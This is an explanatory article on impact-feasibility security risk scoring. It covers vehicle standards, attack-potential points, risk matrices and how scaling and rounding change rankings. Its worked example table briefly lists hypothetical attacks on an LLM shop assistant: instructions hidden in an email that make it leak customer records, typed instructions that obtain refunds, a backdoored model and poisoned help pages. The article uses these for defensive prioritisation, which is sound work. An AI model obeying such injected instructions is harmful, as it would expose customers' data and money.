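# Scoring Attacks by Impact and Feasibility: How Scaling, Rounding and Category Boundaries Change a Risk Ranking

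## How two ratings become a risk level

Impact–feasibility scoring helps analysts decide which attacks on a system to deal with first. For each attack, an analyst rates the harm it would do and how easy it is to carry out, combines the two ratings into a single score, and converts that score to one of a few risk levels, often five. Analysts apply the method to cars, industrial control systems and software built on AI models. The arithmetic is simple, but it involves several choices, so two analysts who agree on every fact about the attacks can still end up with different attacks at the top.

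The impact rating is the category, for example from 1 to 5, that the analyst gives to the harm an attack would do if it succeeded. The chance of failure does not affect this rating. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), a scheme for rating AI projects, also treats impact as severity given that the attack works. The feasibility rating is the category for how easy it is to successfully carry out the actions that make up the attack, which is how the vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines attack feasibility. *FRAME* (2025), a method for attacks on machine-learning systems, ties feasibility to the conditions of the system under evaluation, so the same attack may be easy against one installation and close to impossible against another.

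Feasibility is different from probability, frequency and likelihood. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), which reproduces the international vocabulary of risk management, defines probability as a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that measures the chance of an event. Frequency is the number of events per unit of time. Likelihood is the broadest term and covers any description of the chance of an event, in words or figures. Feasibility affects all three, since easy attacks attract more people and fail less often. But a very easy attack can still have a probability near zero if nobody gains anything from it.

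Ratings from 1 to 5 usually form an ordinal scale, whose values give only an order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, contrasts this with a ratio scale, on which the ratios between values also carry meaning. Ten kilograms is twice as heavy as five, but an impact rating of 4 is worse than a 2 without necessarily being twice as bad. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, remarks that the letters A to E would work equally well as labels, which is why arithmetic on the ratings is suspect.

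A risk matrix is a table that assigns a risk level to every pair of ratings. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) describes tables with frequency on one side and severity on the other; the security version uses feasibility instead of frequency. Organizations use the risk level to decide how to treat each attack. The high-risk set consists of the attacks whose level reaches the threshold for priority treatment.

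### Why security analysts rate feasibility

Safety engineers, who deal with failures and accidents, usually rate how often something happens. Krisper discusses two of their schemes. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882C, rates hazards from frequent to improbable. The car safety standard ISO 26262 rates how often drivers meet a dangerous situation, from less than once a year for the great majority of them to almost every drive. Engineers can base such ratings on counts. A brake part wears out at much the same rate whether or not anyone wants to harm the car's owner, and with enough cars on the road, engineers can estimate that rate.

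An attacker chooses whether to act, when, and against whom. Braband argues that the kind of statistics used in safety do not carry over to security because targeted attacks do not occur at random, and the situation can change suddenly when a new vulnerability becomes known. A flaw that nobody has used in ten years may attract thousands of attackers in the week after someone publishes a method for exploiting it.

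Attack records are also often incomplete. *How hard can it be?* (2024) notes that security analysts often have records of successful attack steps but none of failed attempts. Forty recorded successes could come from fifty attempts, a success rate of 80%, or from fifty thousand, a rate of 0.08%, and analysts can't tell which from the successes alone. The paper estimates probabilities from publicly known attack campaigns and treats the results as useful mainly for ordering systems from less to more secure.

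The effort an attack takes is easier to judge than its likelihood, because an analyst can estimate the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment required without knowing how many people have tried it. But Breier and Hou (2026) argue in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that the time and equipment needed to attack a vehicle's hardware depend on implementation details, which an analyst cannot determine from the architecture. An analyst who rates feasibility "very low" is therefore claiming that the hardware resists attack, possibly without anyone having checked.

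The feasibility rating leaves out whether an attacker wants to carry out the attack. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which Braband quotes, bases the likelihood of hostile acts on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. Feasibility relates only to capability, and it reflects how much an attack requires rather than how much any actual attacker has. Like feasibility, NIST's likelihood is not a probability. A footnote in the guidance, reproduced in the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, describes it as a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and expert judgment.

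Some analysts think this move away from probability goes too far. The FAIR Institute, which promotes quantitative analysis of information risk, argues in *Examining a Defense of NIST 800-30* that a probability estimate does not need large volumes of historical data. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) offers one way to make an estimate without them. The defender models the attacker's decision, represents uncertainty about the attacker's preferences and beliefs as random quantities, and simulates the attacker's best choice to obtain a probability distribution. The paper's example estimates how many times, between 0 and 30, a competitor will try to flood a company's service with traffic. This method lets the defender estimate a probability when records are too scarce to calculate one from past attacks, but the defender has to guess what the attacker wants. Feasibility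 ratings require less of the analyst, which probably explains much of their popularity.

Two scales called likelihood can measure different things. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a framework for generative AI, rates feasibility on a 1-to-5 scale called likelihood. An attack scores 1 if it needs significant resources and has no public tools, and 5 if automated tools make it possible with minimal expertise. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, defines likelihood as the probability that an attack path succeeds under real-world conditions. Comparing the two sets of scores therefore requires reading the scale descriptions first.

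### The procedure in six steps

Published schemes differ in detail, but most follow these steps or a shortened form of them. At each step the analyst makes a choice that the facts about the attack do not determine.

1. Rate impact. The analyst sorts the harm from each attack into a category. This means choosing how many categories to have, whose harm counts, and where the cut-offs lie, a cut-off being the boundary value at which a rating or a score passes into the next category. It is also possible to switch the rating off. In its experiments, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* gives every attack technique the same impact, so that only changes in feasibility move the results.

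2. Rate feasibility. Here the main choice is the yardstick. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, list three for vehicles: attack potential, which is a points total for the effort an attack needs (more points mean lower feasibility); the distance from which the attacker can act; and the exploitability part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The analyst must also decide what to do when several routes lead to the same harm. The usual answer is to let the easiest route set the rating.

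3. Combine. A formula or a table turns the two ratings into a combined score. *STRIDE-AI* and *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* both multiply. A common matrix based on ISO 27005, a general standard for information security risk, in effect adds: its entries run from 0 to 8 and rise by one with each step along either side. Some schemes bring in a further factor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score from 1 to 64. The reviewers gave the developer 0% for the precision of its method, because they could not see how it arrived at the ratings that go into the product.

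4. Normalise. Normalisation rescales the combined score to a fixed range, such as 1 to 5. The analyst chooses the range and the way to reach it; two five-point ratings multiply to anything from 1 to 25, and there is more than one way to shrink that. Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021), in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, a risk model for vehicles, give a practical reason for the step. Their model adds up several parameters to obtain each rating, and in its earlier version every new parameter forced users to rework the tables by hand. Dividing by the highest possible total removes the problem. A total of 9 is 0.75 of the maximum with four parameters scored 0 to 3, and 0.60 of it with five.

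5. Round. The rescaled score is seldom a whole number, and a rounding rule turns it into a level. The rule may be to round up, to round down, to take the nearest whole number with halves going up, or to take the nearest with halves going to the even number. A score of 2.5 becomes 3, 2, 3 and 2 under these four rules.

6. Rank and apply a threshold. The analyst puts the attacks in order of level, decides how to treat ties, and fixes the level at which priority treatment begins. Lautenbach and colleagues argue that levels 1 and 2 out of 5 are acceptable in most cases, while granting that the answer depends on the project.

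Not every scheme shows all six steps. A risk matrix combines, normalises and rounds in one lookup. *STRIDE-AI* maps the product directly to named bands: up to 5 is low, 6 to 11 medium, 12 to 19 high, and 20 or more critical. No fractions arise, so the cut-offs at 6, 12 and 20 serve as the rounding rule.

At the other extreme, a draft of IEC 62443-3-2, part of a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, put nearly everything into one formula. The analyst multiplies a likelihood and an impact, each from 1 to 5, and divides by 4, because the draft treats a risk of 4 as tolerable (without any justification, as Braband observes). The analyst then subtracts a quarter, rounds down, and caps the result at 4. This gives a target security level from 0 to 4, which sets the strength of the protection. An attack with impact 4 and likelihood 2 has a product of 8 and gets level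 1, while one with 3 and 3 has a product of 9 and gets level 2. Without the subtraction, every product of 4, 8, 12 or 16 would come out one level higher. The draft failed its vote, which Braband attributes mainly to a poor fit with the rest of the series and to theoretical deficiencies.

### The vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of engineers, published ISO/SAE 21434 in August 2021. It sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It matters partly because UN Regulation No. 155 makes a vehicle-level risk assessment a condition for type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle model. Under the standard, analysts rate the harm to road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) as negligible, moderate, major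 or severe. They rate the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high. From impact and feasibility they determine a risk value, a whole number from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The standard fixes these names and numbers, but Breier and Hou point out that it does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, and Abouelnaga and Jakobs note that a company may obtain the risk value from a matrix or from a formula of its own. Two manufacturers can therefore both comply and still give the same attack different risk values.

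### Seven hypothetical attacks

The seven attacks below, which are hypothetical along with their ratings, show what each scoring choice does. Their target is an online shop's assistant, built on a language model, a program that generates text. The assistant answers customers' questions, reads their emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. Impact runs from 1 (trivial) to 5 (catastrophic), and feasibility from 1 (needs rare skill and large resources) to 5 (anyone with a ready-made tool can do it).

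| Attack | What the attacker does | Impact | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Corrupts the model at its supplier, so that it follows the attacker's commands | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | Hides instructions in an email, which lead the assistant to send out customer records | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C | Types instructions that get the assistant to grant refunds it should refuse | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| D | Takes over an administrator's account and, with it, the whole customer database | 5 | 2 | 10 |
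| E | Floods the assistant with long requests, so that it answers slowly for some hours | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| F | Plants false entries in the help pages that the assistant draws on | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| G | Runs a freely available script that pulls other customers' details through the assistant | 4 | 5 | 20 |

The order by product alone is G, B, C, D, F, E, A. These products are combined scores that still have to be converted into risk levels. On a five-level scale where levels 4 and 5 get priority treatment, between one and four of the seven attacks count as high-risk, depending on the formula.

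## Rating impact and feasibility, and where the category boundaries fall

Each of the seven hypothetical attacks on the shop assistant comes with one impact rating and one feasibility rating. An analyst working on a real system has to combine several kinds of harm into the first rating and several obstacles for the attacker into the second. This step can move an attack up or down a whole category before the ratings are multiplied.

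### Several kinds of harm, one impact rating

ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the analyst with separate ratings for safety, money, operation and privacy, but a ranking usually needs a single impact rating.

The simplest rule is to rate an attack by its worst category. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, who assess products against the standard at exida, note in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that the standard allows this. The rule keeps a grave harm from being hidden by an average, but it gives an attack that does major harm in all four categories the same rating as one that does major harm in only one. It also treats the top of every scale as equally bad, so a car that will not drive can rate the same as a fatal crash.

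Lautenbach and colleagues use a weighted sum in HEAVENS 2.0. Each category gets a value i of 0, 1, 10 or 100, in powers of ten because they take the harm to grow exponentially from one level to the next. Each category also has a weight w, and the analyst calculates

I = (w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + … + wₙiₙ) / (100 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)).

The result lies between 0 and 1. Below 0.01 the impact is negligible, from 0.01 moderate, from 0.05 major, and from 0.45 severe.

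Their worked example is an attack that makes a truck's speed limiter slow the truck unnecessarily. They add a fifth category, the fleet owner's finances, and weight it and safety at 10, while the driver's finances, operation and privacy each get a weight of 1. The attack scores 1 for safety, 100 for operation, since the truck may become unusable, 10 for the fleet owner's finances and 0 for the other two. The weighted sum is 10 + 100 + 100 = 210 out of a possible 2,300, or 0.091, which rates as major. Rating the attack by its worst category alone would have made it severe.

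Under the same weights, attacks that only injure people are rated one category lower than their safety value alone would suggest. A crash that may kill someone and has no other effect scores 1,000 out of 2,300, or 0.435, just short of severe. Serious injuries that the victim will probably survive score 0.043, which is moderate, and light injuries score 0.004, which is negligible. Without the fleet owner's category, the potentially fatal crash scores 1,000 out of 1,300, or 0.77, and is severe. Its rating drops because the analyst added a kind of harm that it does not cause. Because the scores are normalised, the tables still work after such an addition, but the ratings of existing attacks may change.

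A weighted sum has the advantage of making explicit that a death matters more than a breakdown. An analyst can keep this advantage and still prevent the result from falling below the safety rating by using that rating as a minimum.

Analysts can also keep the categories separate. In EVITA, an earlier research project on vehicle network security, each kind of harm gets its own risk value. Abouelnaga and Jakobs apply this method to an attacker who makes roadside equipment announce false speed limits. On a scale from R0 to R7+, they get R5 for safety, R4 for money and R6 for operation, the last partly because drivers would lose confidence in the system. Separate values lose less information than a single number, but anyone ranking the attack against others still needs a rule for choosing among the three.

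Schemes also draw the levels within a category differently. EVITA's levels for financial loss rise in steps of roughly €10, €100 and €1,000 for the road user. HEAVENS describes its levels in words, up to a loss that threatens an organisation's existence, because €100,000 is trivial for one organisation and ruinous for another, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs remark. Practitioners told Lautenbach and colleagues that the financial category was hard to rate because injuries, breakdowns and leaked data all cost money. A weighted sum can therefore count the same harm twice. Fowler and Maple (2022), in *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments*, add that assessors overlook the number of vehicles an attack reaches, though EVITA raises the severity when an attack harms several vehicles.

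### Attack potential: five factors and three cut-offs

Attack potential comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The analyst gives points for five factors and reads the feasibility rating from the total. Breier and Hou list the example values in ISO/SAE 21434:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
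| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The highest possible total is 57.

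Suppose a thief wants to copy the software of a control unit in someone else's car through a debug port, a connector for engineers that the manufacturer forgot to lock. The work takes less than a day (0), and a proficient attacker (3) can do it with public information (0) and standard tools (0), but removing and replacing the unit unnoticed is difficult (10). The total is 13, so the feasibility is high. If the analyst thinks the job would take two days, the total is 14 and the feasibility is medium. The car's owner has unlimited access, so the same one-day job scores 3, and its feasibility is also high. The ten-point difference between the thief and the owner therefore doesn't change the rating, but the one point for an extra day does.

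This happens because the bands are unequal. The high band covers fourteen totals, while the medium band covers six and the low band five. An attack that needs only strictly confidential information scores 11, and one that needs several experts with specialised equipment scores 12, so both are rated highly feasible. EVITA splits the same range in two, between 9 and 10, and would put the owner's attack one level above the thief's. When most of the attacks on a list score under 14, the standard gives them the same feasibility rating, so their order depends on impact.

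The elapsed-time score also jumps by 13 points, to 17, when an attack takes slightly more than one month instead of one month. High feasibility requires a total of 13 or less, so no attack that takes longer than a month can have it, however easy the attack is in every other respect. An analyst's choice between "four weeks" and "five weeks" can therefore determine the rating, though few people could defend such a precise estimate for an attack that nobody has yet tried.

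The published versions of the table also differ. For an attack of up to six months, Abouelnaga and Jakobs, describing EVITA, give 10 points, while Röttgermann and colleagues give 4 in the table they attribute to ISO/SAE 21434. If an expert with specialised equipment, public information and unlimited access needs six months for an attack, the expertise and equipment contribute 10 points. The total is then 27, 20 or 14 depending on the table, and the feasibility is very low, low or medium. Anyone checking a finished assessment should therefore look at the points before the ratings.

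Some analysts replace the standard's points with their own. *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, by Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, assesses an electric window with 1 to 4 points per factor and cut-offs at 5, 10 and 15. The five factors total at least 5, so only an attack that scores the minimum on every factor has high feasibility, whereas the standard's high band is generous. Two of the paper's four attack paths total 12 and 13, which gives them low feasibility. Under the standard's points, the same judgements total 31 and 35, both far into the very low band.

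### Three methods that do not agree

Attack potential is one of three example methods in the standard's annex. Another, the attack-vector method, rates feasibility only by how close the attacker must be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent position such as the same local network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

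The remaining method takes the exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws. The formula is

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

where V stands for the attack vector, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and U for whether a user has to do something. Larger values mean an easier attack. A score of 1.05 or less gives very low feasibility. For physical attacks V is 0.20, and even with the other three factors at their maximum E reaches only 0.91. Every attack that needs physical access therefore has very low feasibility under both the CVSS and the attack-vector method.

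For network attacks, the two methods can give feasibility ratings at opposite ends of the scale. For example, an attack with high complexity (0.44) that needs high privileges (0.27) and a user's help (0.62) has an E of 0.51, with V at 0.85, the value for network attacks. Its feasibility is therefore very low, but under the attack-vector method it is high.

Costantino and colleagues report that Powley and colleagues at Coventry University compared the three methods in 2021, using the draft of the standard, and found them neither equivalent nor interchangeable. Choosing the wrong one could lead to misinformed decisions about risk. Costantino and colleagues propose further work to establish which method comes closest to real feasibility in each field of application.

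Their window example shows how a change of method can reverse a ranking. An attacker who wants to disable the sensor that stops a window from closing on someone's hand can use the vehicle's network connection or plug into the diagnostic port under the dashboard. The attack-vector method, which is based only on distance, rates the network route as easy and the port route as having very low feasibility. Under the attack-potential method, with the standard's points, the network route totals 31, which is very low feasibility, and the port route totals 17, which is medium. An analyst using the attack-vector method would work on the network connection first, while one using attack potential would start with the port.

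The evidence against the distance-based ratings is fairly strong for hardware. Breier and Hou examined ten successful published attacks on vehicle components, all carried out by researchers who had the units in hand. The attack-vector and CVSS methods rate the feasibility of all ten as very low, so even severe impact produces a risk value of only 2 in the standard's example table. Yet in eight of the ten, the attacker obtained a secret common to many vehicles or defeated a check that the unit's other protections depended on. In two attacks on keyless entry, an attacker who had extracted a single key from one device could clone other owners' remote controls after eavesdropping on one or two signals. Because Breier and Hou selected successful attacks, the ten cases can't show how often the low rating is right, but they do show that needing physical access once is a poor guide to the difficulty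 of what follows.

Attack potential avoids this cap, but its result depends heavily on who the analyst assumes is attacking, and when. Breier and Hou rate an electromagnetic pulse that makes a control unit skip its check of new software. The first person to develop the attack may need up to six months, and the total is 27. Once someone has published the method, a follower needs about a week to attack the same device, and the total is 11 for an owner, 15 for a workshop that has the vehicle for some days, and 21 for a thief. Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower, since vehicles stay on the road for well over a decade, and assuming the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause the harm. Certifiers of smart cards rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, a distinction that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make.

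Rating feasibility by the attacker's distance is cruder, but analysts will seldom disagree about whether an attack needs physical access. Lautenbach and colleagues use a simplified version as a first pass, rating remote attacks high and physical attacks low, and then suggest a full rating for the threats with the highest risk values. This saves effort, but a physical attack that the first pass rates too low may never get a full rating.

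### Attack potential against HEAVENS

Many companies rate feasibility with the original HEAVENS scheme instead of the standard's attack potential points. HEAVENS leaves out elapsed time, on the ground that the other factors already imply it, and scores each of the remaining four from 0 to 3. In 2025, Röttgermann and colleagues tested whether the two methods give matching results. HEAVENS has five threat levels and the standard has four feasibility ratings, so they merged the top two threat levels. Totals of 0 to 3 became high, 4 to 6 medium, 7 to 9 low, and 10 to 12 very low. Attack potential also needs a score for elapsed time, which they set to half the sum of the standard's points for the other four factors.

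Four factors with four levels each make 256 combinations. Röttgermann and colleagues report that HEAVENS gives the same rating as attack potential in 189 of them, a higher rating in 55 and a lower one in 12. The ratings never differ by more than one step. They conclude that HEAVENS, used in this way, gives results comparable to attack potential. Only the 12 lower ratings, about 5%, could cause a company to miss a risk it should reduce. They expect larger differences from the CVSS and attack-vector methods, which the standard also recommends.

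That reasoning is sensible for deciding whether to treat a given attack, but a ranking is harder to preserve because it depends on how attacks compare with each other. Raising every rating by one step would mostly keep the order, but on these figures HEAVENS changes the category of 67 of the 256 combinations, about one in four, some up and some down. An attack that moves from low to medium can tie with one that was ranked above it, or overtake it if that one moves down. The share that changes category in a real list could be much larger or smaller, because real attacks are not spread evenly over the 256 combinations.

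The paper's counts do not follow from its printed rule. For example, an attack that needs an expert (6) and strictly confidential information (11), but has unlimited access and uses standard equipment, has four scores that add up to 17. The derived elapsed time is 8.5, and the total of 25.5 gives very low feasibility. HEAVENS gives the same attack 2 + 3 = 5 points, which is medium, two steps away. Across all 256 combinations, the printed rule gives very low feasibility under attack potential in 150 cases, and HEAVENS gives it in at most 35, so the two cannot agree in more than 141. A full count gives fewer than 100 matches and 44 cases two steps apart. In nearly all the disagreements, HEAVENS rates the attack as easier. Perhaps the authors used a different calculation from the one they printed. Until that is clear, their counts are weak support for treating the two schemes as equivalent.

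Even with its arithmetic corrected, the comparison would still derive elapsed time from the other four factors. It would therefore exclude attacks that take little skill but a long time, which are the ones for which leaving out time matters most. For example, an attack that a layman could carry out with public information, ordinary tools and unlimited access, but only over seven months, has medium feasibility under the standard and high feasibility under HEAVENS.

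The cut-offs also differ between versions of HEAVENS. Lautenbach and colleagues moved them in version 2.0, so that a total of 3 on the original scale becomes medium and totals of 5 and 6 become low. Those three totals account for 104 of the 256 combinations, and each is rated one step lower than in the mapping that Röttgermann and colleagues use.

### Where raters disagree

So far only the scheme has changed while the inputs stayed fixed. In practice, analysts also disagree about the inputs, and they complain most about the window of opportunity. In *A supplier’s perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) describe their first months of applying the standard at a company that supplies vehicle manufacturers directly. They found limits to how realistic and consistent its feasibility ratings are. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner's group singled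 out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand in very different ways. Kamtam and colleagues found that this factor does not separate remote attacks from physical ones.

The name "window of opportunity" covers two things. Sandberg, Bokesand and Thorsson, whose work Lautenbach and colleagues build on, split it into the kind of access an attacker needs and how long the target is exposed. Access ranges from taking a component apart to reaching it over the internet. Exposure ranges from a single rare moment, such as the programming of a part in the factory, to a function that is always on. A small table combines the two into one level, so a service that an attacker can reach from anywhere, but only at a rare moment, is rated medium. Without the split, one analyst may think of the internet connection and answer "unlimited", while another thinks of the rare moment and answers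 "difficult". These answers are 10 points apart in the standard, which is enough to move an attack from high feasibility to low, skipping medium.

These practitioners' reports show that disagreement is common enough to slow projects down, but they do not measure how often two competent teams would rate the same attack differently. Breier and Hou hope that their explicit decision rules will improve consistency, but they leave that measurement to future work.

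Some researchers doubt that more careful wording is enough. In *PSP Framework*, Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) question the use of feasibility models from information technology for vehicles. Schröder and Breier studied attacks on machine-learning models in automated driving and conclude that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

Raters may also agree and all be wrong in the same direction. In *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, Smith (2009) looked at risk matrices from industry for the distortions of probability and value that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described. Likelihood ratings clustered near the middle of the scale, consequence ratings were systematically too high, and there was a bias along the diagonal of the matrix. The matrices rated likelihood rather than attack feasibility, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but there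 is little reason to think security analysts are free of these biases.

Suppose crowding puts all the analyst's feasibility ratings for the shop assistant one step closer to 3 than they should be, while the impact ratings are correct. Attack D, the takeover of an administrator's account, goes from 5 × 2 = 10 to 5 × 3 = 15. Attack B, the hidden instructions in an email, goes from 4 × 4 = 16 to 4 × 3 = 12, and attack C, the undeserved refunds, goes from 15 to 12. D rises from fourth place to second. Attack A, the corrupted model, goes from 5 to 10 and rises from last place to fifth. Crowding moves up the attacks that are harmful and hard to carry out, even though no rating is off by more than one step.

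An analyst who adds one to every impact rating on a scale that ends at 5 can no longer distinguish a serious attack from a catastrophic one, because both get a 5.

### Taking the ratings from a database

One way to rely less on analysts' judgement is to use published ratings. In *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) use CAPEC, the MITRE Corporation's public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. Each entry gives a likelihood, a required skill level and a typical severity. They score likelihood and skill as 1, 3 or 5 for low, medium and high, and add the two. A sum of up to 2 makes the attack unlikely, 3 to 6 possible, and more than 6 likely. They use the catalogue's severity as the impact rating, and a table combines it with the likelihood category to give a risk value from 1 to 5.

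They tested the method on an example from the standard's annex, in which an attacker reaches a car's headlamp system through Bluetooth. When the attacker floods the system with messages so that the headlamps stay on low beam, both the standard's example and the new method give a risk value of 2. When the attacker fakes a signal to switch the headlamps off at night, the standard's example gives 4 and the new method gives 3. With a high-risk threshold at level 4, the new method would therefore remove this second attack from the high-risk set.

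The difference appears to come from the impact ratings in the tables of Marques and colleagues, although they attribute it to how they calculate feasibility and suggest that their result may be more realistic. Their method rates the feasibility of the faked signal as possible, the middle of its three levels, much as the standard's example rates it medium. But the catalogue lists the severity of the matching Bluetooth attack as high, one below the top, whereas the standard's example has severe impact because the driver may hit a tree in the dark. With the top severity, the method's table would also give 4. The catalogue describes what an attack typically does to a Bluetooth device and cannot cover what happens when the device controls a car's lights.

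The agreement in the flooding case isn't reassuring either, because it depends on an error in the printed scoring, which gives more points to attacks that need more skill and so counts them as more feasible. The flooding attack needs little skill and gets 1 point. With the skill scale reversed, it would get 5, its sum would rise from 4 to 8, and it would count as likely, with a risk value of 3 instead of 2. The faked signal needs medium skill, so its score would not change. The method's risk value would then be higher than the standard's example for flooding and lower for the faked signal.

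With a catalogue, two teams that choose the same entry start from the same numbers, but each team still has to choose the entry and rate the impact on its own system.

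## Combining the ratings: product, sum, maximum or table

Once every attack has an impact rating and a feasibility rating, the analyst can multiply the two, add them, take the higher or the lower, or look the pair up in a table. The four arithmetic rules give these results for the attacks on the shop assistant:

| Attack | Impact, feasibility | Product | Sum | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
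| G (script) | 4, 5 | 20 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| B (email) | 4, 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C (refunds) | 3, 5 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| D (administrator) | 5, 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| F (help pages) | 3, 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| E (flooding) | 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A (corrupted model) | 5, 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

A product treats the ratings as quantities, so a score of 2 implies twice as much as a score of 1, as eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* explains. With labels 1 to 5, a step from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while a step from 4 to 5 raises it by a quarter. A sum gives every step the same weight. The maximum ignores the lower rating, so attack A, which needs rare skill, ties with attack G, which needs a free script. The minimum ignores the higher rating and puts A last. In a table, the author sets the result for each pair of ratings separately.

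With labels 1 to 5, the product and the sum rarely contradict each other. The 25 cells of a 5 by 5 matrix form 300 pairs, and the two rules rank only four of those pairs in opposite orders. Each of the four compares a cell rated 5 and 1 with a cell rated 2 and 3. The product and the sum differ more in their ties. The product leaves 12 pairs tied, the sum 30 and the maximum 70. For a plain ranking, the choice between adding and multiplying matters less than the choice of labels.

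### Scale types and the relabelling test

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four types according to how the numbers can change without losing their meaning. Football shirt numbers form a nominal scale. They only tell the players apart, so any two players can swap numbers. The numbers on an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, can change in any way that keeps their order. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere but the zero is a convention. On a ratio scale, such as length, the values can only be multiplied by the same positive number, as in a conversion from feet to inches.

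A conclusion is meaningful if it stays true under every change of numbers that the scale type allows. For example, a plank that is longer than another in feet is also longer in inches. This test is much harder to pass for ordinal data, because the conclusion must hold under any relabelling that keeps the order. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, show that a comparison of two averages fails it. The average of 3 and 5 is 4, which is less than 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Relabelling 1, 3, 5 and 8 as 1, 4, 7 and 8 keeps the order, but the first average becomes 5.5 and the second stays at 4.5.

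Products have the same problem. With labels 1 to 5, attack F (impact 3, feasibility 3) scores 9 and ranks above attack E (impact 2, feasibility 4), which scores 8. If an analyst relabels the five categories 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, F still scores 3 × 3 = 9, but E scores 2 × 5 = 10 and moves ahead. This is a ranking reversal, a change in the order of two attacks that comes from a scoring choice and not from any new fact about them. The other five attacks keep their places, with G at 40, B at 25, C at 24, D at 16 and A at 8.

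Adding the ratings has the same problem. E and F tie at 6 under the usual labels, but E leads 7 to 6 if the labels are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and F leads 8 to 7 if they are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6.

### How much of a 5 by 5 matrix is safe

If one attack rates at least as high as another on both axes, and higher on at least one, its product stays larger under any relabelling that uses positive numbers and keeps the categories in order. G scores above B, for example, because the two have equal impact and G is easier to carry out.

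In a 5 by 5 matrix, this settles the order of 200 of the 300 pairs of cells. Each cell shares a row or column with eight others, so 25 × 8 / 2 = 100 pairs differ on only one axis. The cells in each of the other 200 pairs are opposite corners of a rectangle. There are ten ways to choose two rows and ten ways to choose two columns, which gives 100 rectangles with two diagonals each. Along one diagonal, both ratings rise together, so the order is settled. Along the other, one rating rises as the other falls, and the order of these 100 pairs depends entirely on the labels if the analyst can label the two axes independently.

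A real list of attacks can have a larger share of unsafe pairs than the matrix as a whole. The seven attacks form 21 pairs, and 12 of them are unsafe because A and D combine very high impact with low feasibility. An analyst who thinks catastrophic harm is far worse than the category below it might label impact 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 and keep the feasibility labels from 1 to 5. Attack D then scores 40 and comes first, while A rises from last place to a tie with G at 20.

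If both axes must use the same labels, fewer pairs can change order. Of the 100 unsafe pairs, 10 are mirror images such as (2, 4) and (4, 2), which always tie, and another 50 keep the same order whatever the shared labels are. The remaining 40, including E and F, can still change order. But shared labels need their own justification, because they imply that category 3 for impact and category 3 for feasibility are the same amount of something, and it is hard to say what that something is.

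Marichal and Mesiar work out which formulas pass the test in general. If all the ratings lie on one shared ordinal scale, the minimum, the maximum and closely related formulas pass. If the scales are independent, a continuous formula passes only if it uses just one of the ratings. The maximum, for example, fails on independent scales. Under the usual labels it ranks E (4) above F (3), but if the analyst labels the impact categories 10 to 50, it ranks F (30) above E (20) because feasibility no longer affects the result.

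A rule can pass the test without using arithmetic. An analyst can sort by impact and use feasibility only to break ties, and relabelling the ratings will not change the order. This rule ranks the seven attacks D, A, G, B, C, F, E, so the shop would deal with a corrupted model from its supplier before a script that anyone can run today. Passing the test shows only that a ranking does not depend on arbitrary numbers, and the ranking can still be a poor guide to where to spend money.

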